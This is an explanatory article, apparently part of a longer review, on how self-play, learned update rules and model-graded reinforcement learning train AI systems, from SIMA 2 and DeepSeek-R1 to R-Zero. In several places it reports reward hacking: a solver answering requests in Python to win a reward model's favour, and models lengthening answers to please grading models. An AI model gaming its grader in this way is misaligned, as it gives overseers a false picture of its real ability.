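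The team then placed SIMA 2 in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had not seen in training. One Gemini model proposes a task based on the current situation. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The scoring instructions also penalize unnecessary actions. People wrote these instructions and adjusted them until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of recordings.

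To separate the effect of practice from that of new tasks, the team first had SIMA 2 practice a fixed list of tasks provided by people, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. At first SIMA 2 succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game.

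The same kind of Gemini grader supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so part of the gain may come from the agent learning what that grader scores highly. The team's second experiment depends less on the grader. Gemini also chose the tasks, with a prompt to concentrate on skills that advance the game and skills where the agent was weak. The agent learned to use ASKA's crafting menu, which it had failed to use before. People then guided the original and self-trained versions of the agent through the game. The self-trained version got much further and built a shelter within an hour.

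*SIMA 2* claims in its abstract that the agent can learn new skills "from scratch" in a new environment. "Without new human demonstrations" would be more accurate, since the agent had already been trained on a great deal of human gameplay before it entered ASKA.

In a final experiment, SIMA 2 practised in cities generated by a neural network, Genie 3. This is another Google DeepMind system, and it creates interactive scenes from a text description or an image. SIMA 2 improved on nearly all its tasks in these cities, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in generated natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Nobody had programmed the rules of these worlds, though people chose which kinds of scene to create. The evidence is early, because the tasks were mostly about finding and reaching things and Gemini was again the grader.

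The three systems divide the work differently:

| System | Possible worlds | Choice of tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | People define the maze and its parts | A network builds each maze | A rule that people wrote |
| AdA | People write XLand's objects and rule language | Random drawing, then automatic selection | The software checks the goal condition |
| SIMA 2 in ASKA | A commercial game | Gemini, with a prompt from people | Gemini, with instructions that people calibrated |

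As the tasks became more like ordinary requests, grading by a trained model replaced exact scoring. SIMA 2 could practise in a game that gave it no usable reward, but only by relying on Gemini to grade its attempts.

### Learning the update rule

All these systems still learned by formulas that researchers had devised. The third job was to learn the formula itself, by training on two levels.

On the inner level, an agent with adjustable numbers $\theta$ learns in the usual way, except that its update rule has adjustable numbers of its own, $\eta$. On the outer level, a second process changes $\eta$ so that agents learn better. In simplified form:

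$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}L_{\eta}(\theta), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\,\nabla_{\eta}J(\theta')$$

$L_{\eta}$ is the loss that the agent reduces under the current rule, and $J$ measures how well the agent performs after its update. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for a gradient, the direction in which a small change increases a quantity fastest, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The second gradient, $\nabla_{\eta}J$, is the meta-gradient, which measures how a small change to the rule would have changed what the agent learned and therefore its later performance.

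The earlier two-action example shows the idea, with the learning rate $\alpha$ as the only adjustable part of the rule. The first update raises the probability of the better action to $1/(1+e^{-\alpha/2})$, which is 0.62 when $\alpha$ is 1. The slope of this probability with respect to $\alpha$ is about 0.12, so a higher learning rate would have worked better. An outer step of size 1 raises $\alpha$ to 1.12, and a new agent that starts from zero reaches 0.64 after its first update.

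If the outer process continued in that example, it would keep increasing the learning rate forever, because the rewards are never misleading and faster learning is always better. The resulting rule would be useless in a game that involves luck. A learned rule therefore needs varied training environments, or it will suit only the ones it was trained in.

The first meta-gradient methods adjusted a few settings of a hand-written formula, such as how strongly to discount future rewards. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether a program could find the whole rule, including what an agent should predict. Most hand-written methods have the agent predict a value, but theirs did not assume this. They report that a rule learned in toy environments could train agents to "non-trivial performance" on Atari. This was surprising, but the learned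 rule was far from replacing the best hand-written ones.

A largely overlapping team did better five years later. *disco rl*, the project page for the *Nature* paper "Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms" (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a neural network, called the meta-network, that computes each agent's loss from the agent's own predictions and rewards. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first agents follow a random learning rule. Each agent in a large population plays in its own environment, and all share the meta-network. The outer process estimates how well the agents do and adjusts the meta-network accordingly.

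Besides its policy, each agent produces extra predictive outputs with no preassigned meaning. The meta-network in effect determines what they should predict. The team later found that some predicted large rewards, and others predicted how uncertain the agent would soon be about its next action.

The team discovered the first finished rule, Disco57, using the same 57 Atari games that MuZero had played. They then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on two collections of games not used to discover it: ProcGen, whose levels are generated by a program, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. They discovered a second rule, Disco103, using all three collections. They then tested both rules on three more games: Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon game; and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

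On these benchmarks, the learned rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods. They also worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than the agents used to discover them. Results improved as the team increased the number and variety of environments.

People still did a good deal in the outer loop. They chose the environments, relied on the scores built into them, designed the meta-network, and decided that agents should have a policy and a set of free predictions. They also wrote the outer update rule by hand and built software that ran hundreds of agents in parallel and, after a fault, could resume exactly where it had stopped.

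The outer rule, which was used to find Disco103, also never changed. Disco103 improved the training of agents but not the search for better learning rules, so the process falls short of recursive self-improvement.

Meta-gradients are one of several ways to search for a rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several, including evolution and language models that propose new algorithms as code. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models write programs and an evolutionary process keeps the better ones. According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a summary on an AI course site, AlphaEvolve found new learning algorithms that outperformed the best existing ones in games with hidden information. Unlike a meta-network, these algorithms are code that researchers can read and edit.

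## 2022 to early 2025: language models trained on their own answers

Unlike board games and mazes, most requests to a chatbot have no score that software can compute. For example, no rule determines which of two condolence letters is better, and careful readers may disagree. Software can check the answers to some questions exactly, such as sums, but a correct answer can still come from bad reasoning.

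A language model also can't start from random play, because random words almost never form a sentence worth rewarding. So researchers started from base models, much as AlphaStar started from human replays. They still needed a way to grade the models' answers, and between 2022 and early 2025 they tried graders ranging from paid contractors to a proof checker.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

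Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's choices between outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot the movement, which would be hard to define in a formula.

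OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe three steps. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts the ranking:

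$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If the person chose B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. In the last step, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the model that had imitated the contractors.

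Human evaluators preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to answers from GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. A reward model can score far more answers than people could read, so people no longer have to judge each attempt. But it only approximates their judgment, and long training against it tends to produce answers that it scores too highly.

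### Constitutional AI

Anthropic replaced many of the human comparisons with comparisons made by a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model already trained to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model wrote an answer, criticized it using a principle picked at random from a short list that people had written, and revised it. Training on the revised answers produced a less harmful model.

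That model then wrote pairs of answers to more such prompts. For each pair, a judge model chose the answer that better fitted one of the principles. These choices trained a reward model, and reinforcement learning continued as in RLHF.

In tests with human raters, the final model was less harmful than comparable RLHF models and gave fewer evasive replies. People no longer labeled answers as harmful or harmless, but they still taught the reward model what counts as helpful by comparing answers. Overtraining made some models preachy or led them to add stock reassurances to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

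### STaR: keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

When a question has a known answer, grading only requires comparing the model's answer with it. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) graded answers this way in *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"). They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer for thousands of training questions. They kept only the attempts that reached the known answer, trained the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. This amounts to simple reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong attempts have no effect on training.

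A question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training set, so the loop stalls once the model can't answer any of the remaining questions. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each question it had missed and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on that reasoning as if it had been produced without the answer.

On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone, 68.8% after the basic loop and 72.5% with hints. It scored 60.0% when trained on the answers without any reasoning. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% when trained the same way. On school mathematics problems, GPT-J reached only 10.7% with the loop, compared with 5.8% when trained on answers alone, and hints hardly helped. The model had produced usable reasoning for fewer than a third of the training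 problems.

The filter also checks only the answer. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so some bad reasoning passes.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models: no answer key

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University used no answer key. They first trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written requests and answers, plus a smaller set of examples that taught it to grade answers on a five-point scale. The model then wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts and graded them itself. Further training made the highest-graded answer to each prompt more likely and the lowest-graded one less likely, and the new model repeated the process.

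GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger system. The share of comparisons in which it judged the model's answer better rose from 9.9% before self-grading to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The model also became a somewhat better grader, agreeing with human rankings slightly more often.

These gains were much smaller in mathematics and reasoning than in writing. The model's average answer also more than doubled in length, which probably raised its scores because model judges tend to favor long answers. The experiment ended after two rounds, too early to show where the gains would level off. A follow-up by a partly overlapping team, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), reports that such loops saturate quickly and attributes this to a grader that improves too little. In the follow-up, the model also practiced grading its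 own grades.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: rules instead of judges

Rewards based on human preference are subjective, but software can verify answers in mathematics and code, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such verifiable answers to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described the method that September in a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

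DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. It skipped the usual next step, training on worked solutions, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The model received a question and a short instruction to write its reasoning between two markers and then its answer between two others. The instruction did not describe how to reason.

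The longer preprint of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the reasoning questions that DeepSeek collected for reinforcement learning. They include 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them generated by software. Each question had a reference answer or a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

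The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part was 1 if the final answer matched the reference or the code passed its tests, and 0 otherwise. The format part rewarded correct use of the markers. DeepSeek did not use a trained reward model for these questions because, in its experience, long reinforcement learning runs end in reward hacking against such models.

### GRPO, worked through

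The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, which receive rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

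Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. If we ignore the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes every step of the two correct answers more likely and every step of the other six less likely. The group's mean serves the same purpose as the baseline in the two-action example.

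| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a strong effect. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The questions have to match the model's current ability, as an opponent must in self-play.

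The update then increases this quantity:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta\,D_{KL}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The two policies differ because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had changed 15 times by the last batch. The clip limits how much the update can gain from a single answer. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, a correct answer stops contributing once it is 1.2 times as likely as when it was generated. The last term, with a weight $\beta$ of only 0.001, penalizes distance from a reference policy. DeepSeek replaced that reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

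An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, which predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. This prediction is difficult because the model may later correct a mistake and change its approach. GRPO doesn't need the second network. PPO isn't necessarily worse, though. In a DeepSeek test on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning.

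### What R1-Zero learned

Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. According to Guo and colleagues, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Early accounts give a lower figure for single answers, such as 71.0% in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), published seven months before the *Nature* paper.

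The answers also grew much longer during training. The model increasingly checked its work, tried alternatives and went back to earlier steps, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The reinforcement learning stage included no worked solutions that demonstrated these habits. The reward did not directly depend on length, but longer reasoning led to more correct answers, so training favored it.

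Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in length only to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". Their methods section partly contradicts this, because people decided when to allow longer answers, although they did not write the reasoning in them. Until step 8,200, answers could contain at most 32,768 tokens (words or word fragments). DeepSeek then doubled the limit, and both length and accuracy jumped.

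Sun, an outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), called the work "quite influential" among AI researchers.

### Why DeepSeek brought human examples back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one answer. The reward gave it no reason to do otherwise, since a grader that looks only at the result and the markers treats clear and garbled reasoning alike. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and general questions, for which it had no training. DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model and trained a second system, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages:

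1. R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The base model then learned to imitate these examples.
2. Reinforcement learning followed on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly reduced accuracy.
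3. The model trained on about 800,000 further examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning problems for which an earlier version had found the right answer, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

Guo and colleagues tested the system after every stage. The Olympiad in the table is China's 2024 national high school contest, and AlpacaEval estimates how much users would like the answers.

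| Version | AIME 2024 | Chinese Olympiad | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 55.8 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 87.6 |

After stage 1, R1 scored far below R1-Zero in mathematics, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the small number of human examples. Later training closed the gap on the AIME, but R1-Zero remained almost 10 points ahead on the Chinese Olympiad and also led on a test of graduate-level science. R1 was better at programming and far better at following instructions.

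They also changed how it sounded. R1 tends to use "I" in its reasoning, while R1-Zero mostly used "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek chose the "I" style because users like it. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style may inspire unwarranted trust and that it reflects DeepSeek's engineering rather than human-like intelligence.

DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of stage 4, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that they were usable only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. DeepSeek had no dependable reward for tasks such as writing, so it used human annotation for them and kept reinforcement learning short.

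### AlphaProof: a proof checker as grader

DeepSeek excluded proofs because it could not grade them reliably. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof avoided this problem by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. Chen and colleagues rank such formal verifiers as the most reliable kind of grader and a model's assessment of its own work as the least reliable.

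*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which works much like AlphaZero. The state is Lean's current display of the facts established so far and the goals left to prove. An action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by one logical step. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how difficult the rest of the proof will be, and a tree search uses both to look ahead.

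AlphaProof loses 1 point for each tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score higher. If a proof splits into parts, only the longest part counts. Splitting a goal into parts that need 2 and 8 more tactics scores −8, while two parts that need 5 each score −5. AlphaProof therefore learns to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems to train on, because mathematics has no single starting position like the empty board in Go, and people had written very few problems in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini model, trained for the purpose on human and synthetic examples, translated about 1 million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements, often many per problem. Some translations changed the meaning, but this did little harm in training because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the mistranslated statements.

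Before AlphaProof attempted any of the translated statements, its network had learned to predict code and mathematical text, and then to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library. In the main phase, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the statements, Lean checked each attempt, and the network trained on the successful ones. This phase took about 80,000 chip-days, or 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days.

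For the hardest problems, AlphaProof can train again on a single target. A generator writes simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of the problem, and AlphaProof practices on these until it can prove the original. Hubert and colleagues tested it on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, leaving out geometry:

| Computing per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes of search | 33.2% |
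| 12 chip-hours of search | 43.7% |
| 50 chip-days of extra training | 53.9% |
| 500 chip-days of extra training | 58.3% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of ten in computation but by only 4.4 points in results. With extra training, AlphaProof solved more than 70% of the problems in algebra and number theory but only about 20% of those in combinatorics.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July, after trying it on that year's Olympiad problems. It solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five human contestants had solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Hubert and colleagues believe no AI system had reached a medal-level score before.

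AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its solutions, while students have nine hours for the whole contest. It also relied on human experts to translate the problems into Lean by hand, because a proof of a mistranslated problem would have been worthless. Some problems require an answer as well as a proof. For these, a Gemini model generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

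### What people had supplied

People contributed something different to each system:

| System | Examples and judgments from people | Source of the problems | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Model answers and rankings | Prompts from users and contractors | A model trained on the rankings |
| Constitutional AI | Written principles, comparisons of helpfulness | Prompts written by people and models | A model trained partly on another model's choices |
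| STaR | A few worked examples | Existing question sets | Known answers |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | 3,200 answered requests, some graded answers | Prompts that a model wrote from human examples | The model itself, with a scale written by people |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No worked solutions | Mostly exams, contests and puzzles | Reference answers, tests and a format rule |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewritten and checked reasoning, other examples | Similar questions, plus general requests | The same rules, later also reward models |
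| AlphaProof | About 300,000 steps from human proofs | 1 million problems, translated by a model | Lean |

All seven also started from networks trained on text, most of it written by people. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, including a good deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it had not deliberately added text written by other models. The base model had therefore been trained on many worked solutions before R1-Zero's training began. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this allowed the model to produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

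GRPO depends on the model sometimes answering correctly. R1-Zero started with an average of 15.6% on the AIME. At that success rate, a group of 16 answers to a question has a 93% chance of containing at least one correct answer. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 15%, and a model that could not solve the problem at all would learn nothing from it. Researchers still disagree about whether this kind of training adds new abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. Absolute Zero, a method from later in 2025, also removed the human-written questions.

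## 2025 and 2026: models that write their own training problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without worked solutions, but people had written most of its training questions. In 2025, several teams had language models write the questions. In these systems, a proposer writes problems and a solver answers them, and often one model does both. A newly written problem has no answer key and may not have an answer, so each team needed a way to reject bad problems and grade answers to the good ones.

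### Absolute Zero: Python supplies the answer key

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, got their answer key by running code. Each problem comes from a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program returns. Suppose the program reverses a word and drops the first letter, so that "stop" becomes "ots". The model practices three kinds of task:

- Predict the output. The solver sees the program and "stop", and has to answer "ots".
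- Predict the input. The solver sees the program and "ots", and has to find an input that produces it. "Stop" is right, but so is "stow", and Python accepts either.
- Write the program. The solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description in words. Its program must also give the right output for pairs that it has not seen, so it can't pass by listing the known cases.

One language model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. A training step works as follows:

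1. The proposer sees six earlier problems and writes a new program and input, with an instruction to make them different. For the third kind of task, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system discards it if it crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output goes into the answer key.
3. The solver attempts the problem, and Python checks the answer.
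4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. The solver tries each new problem 8 times, and if $s$ is the share of correct attempts, the proposer receives

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loop started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. They trained several models for 500 steps and tested them on standard coding and math benchmarks. Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Coder versions had extra training on code.

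| Starting model | Coding | Math | Gain in overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

In Absolute Zero's tests, self-written problems were roughly as useful as human ones. Its 7B Coder model reached an overall average of 50.4, while the best rival of that size, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6. But that rival started from the ordinary 7B model, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from there. Among models that started from the 7B Coder, the best rival reached 44.3. Llama did slightly better with human-selected problems, at 20.5 against 19.2.

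Math scores improved more than coding scores, although every training problem was about code. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence of general reasoning skill, and point out that other models trained on human-written coding problems gained only 0.65 points in math on average. But most of those models started from Alibaba's instruction-trained model, which already scored 37.0 in math and had less room for improvement.

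It is also unclear how much the proposer learned. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the ordinary 7B model's score rose from 39.8 to 45.4. Training the proposer as well added only 1.4 points.

### R-Zero: a majority vote supplies the answer key

Absolute Zero needs problems whose answers a program can compute. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed that requirement. Their proposer, called the Challenger, writes math problems in ordinary language, and the system treats the Solver's most common answer as the correct one. The Challenger and the Solver start as two copies of the same base model and then train separately. Each round has three stages:

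1. The Challenger trains for 5 steps while the Solver stays fixed. The Solver answers each new question 10 times, and the Challenger earns most when half of the answers agree.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver again answers each one 10 times. The system keeps a question only if between 3 and 7 answers match the most common one, which becomes the label.
3. The Solver trains for 15 steps with GRPO, the group-comparison method used for R1-Zero. An answer that matches the label earns 1 and any other answer earns 0.

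If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\,\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for repetition. If a tenth of the questions in a batch have similar wording, each of them loses 0.1.

The two proposer rewards favor different problems. The table leaves out penalties and assumes 8 attempts in both systems. The first column counts correct answers for Absolute Zero, and answers that match the most common one for R-Zero.

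| Attempts | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for problems that the solver almost never gets right. This works because running the code in Python has already confirmed that the problem has an answer. In R-Zero, a score of 1 of 8 means that all eight answers differ, and the question may make no sense. Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for aiming at a score of one half. How much the Solver can learn from a question is at least proportional to $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, where $\hat{p}$ is the score as a fraction. The product is 0.25 at 4 of 8 but only about 0.19 at 2 of 8.

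That argument assumes the label is correct. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, and the Solver answers 12 five times, 15 four times and 20 once. The label is then 12. The Challenger gets the full reward, the question passes the filter, and training makes the wrong answer more likely. The Challenger learns to write questions that split the vote, and the majority answer is least reliable on those questions.

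### R-Zero's gains and decline

Three rounds raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven math tests from 42.6 to 49.1, and its average on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning from 26.3 to 31.2. With an untrained Challenger, the math average reached 45.0. The 8B model gained about 5 points in math, and two models derived from Llama gained between 2 and 3.

Training the 4B model on an existing set of human-labeled math problems gave better results than R-Zero on six of the ten tests. But the model scored 2.35 points higher when it went through R-Zero first and then trained on those problems than when it trained on them alone.

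The 4B model improved for three rounds, then its performance dropped sharply in the fourth. A 0.6B model peaked after the first. To check the labels, Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. By that standard, 79% of the labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A separate check against Gemini's answers gave lower figures for the same model, falling from 71% in the first round to 49% in the third and 42% in the fourth. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini is a perfect judge, but both checks show that the labels became less accurate.

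This is partly because the questions got harder. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's.

Wrong labels don't fully explain the collapse. The 0.6B model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-written text also reduces variety and amplifies a model's existing biases.

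In another version of the experiment, one model both wrote and solved the problems. Its performance peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were right, possibly because a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but its labels come from running Python code, so overconfidence can't make them wrong.

### What "zero data" leaves out

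In both papers, "zero data" refers only to training problems and answers. The systems still depend on a good deal of human work:

- Both start from a model trained on human text, and Absolute Zero's gains ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 points depending on which one.
- People wrote the prompts. R-Zero's prompt tells the Challenger to act as an expert writer of competition problems and to aim for questions that fewer than 30% of advanced high school students could solve.
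- People chose the task formats, including Absolute Zero's three kinds of code problem and R-Zero's restriction to math.
- Absolute Zero needs a Python executor, along with rules about which programs it may run.

*R-Zero* describes its loop as "fully autonomous", and nobody has to intervene during a round, but somebody has to stop the loop before the fourth round. Huang and colleagues knew when performance peaked because they tested the models on benchmarks with known answers. Zhao and colleagues call for continued oversight, partly because their Llama model produced some alarming reasoning.

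### Language Self-Play: no verifier

Code execution and majority votes can't grade essays or advice. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a separately trained reward model instead. One model both writes requests and answers them. It is trained as a solver to raise the reward model's score, and as a proposer to write requests on which its own answers score badly. A penalty for moving too far from the original model discourages meaningless requests.

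After 1,000 training iterations, one request was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 meters using a single scuba tank. In some runs the game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, useful or not, because such answers scored highly. Kuba and colleagues then had a fixed copy of the original model grade each exchange on a seven-point checklist, and added the grade to both roles' rewards. They report that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely".

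The starting model was Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model that could already follow instructions. GPT-4o judged the self-trained version better than the original in 40.6% of comparisons, against 40.9% for a version trained on an existing set of instructions. Chance would give about a third, because the comparison allows ties. The gain is modest and depends on the judgments of two other models, one that supplied the rewards and GPT-4o, which judged the result.

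### Survive or Collapse: filtering the problems

By 2026, many researchers had reported that self-play becomes unstable, and most tried to fix the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward was the main problem by separating it from the data gate, the filter that controls which self-written problems enter training.

The main task was to predict the output of a Python program, the first of the tasks in Absolute Zero. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played both roles, starting with 32 example problems. With the gate on, a problem entered the training pool only if its program ran without errors and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any response the software could parse was allowed in.

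The solver had one of two rewards. The "checked" reward compared its answer with Python's output. The "agreement" reward did not use Python, and gave each answer in a group of 16 a score equal to the share of the group that agreed with it. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, as judged by Python's output in the checked version and by the proposer's own claimed answer in the agreement version.

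Pu and colleagues ran the same experiment in a tiny artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression produces exactly one whole number. Before training, the model solved about 14% of the test problems in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python, gate on | Python, gate off | Artificial language, gate on | Artificial language, gate off |
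|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | Checked | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Checked | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Checked | – | 0.006 | – | 0.58 |
| Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

In Python, accuracy rose to between 0.67 and 0.71 in every run with the gate but fell to almost zero in every run without it. The gated models also got better at predicting inputs and writing code, while the others got worse at both.

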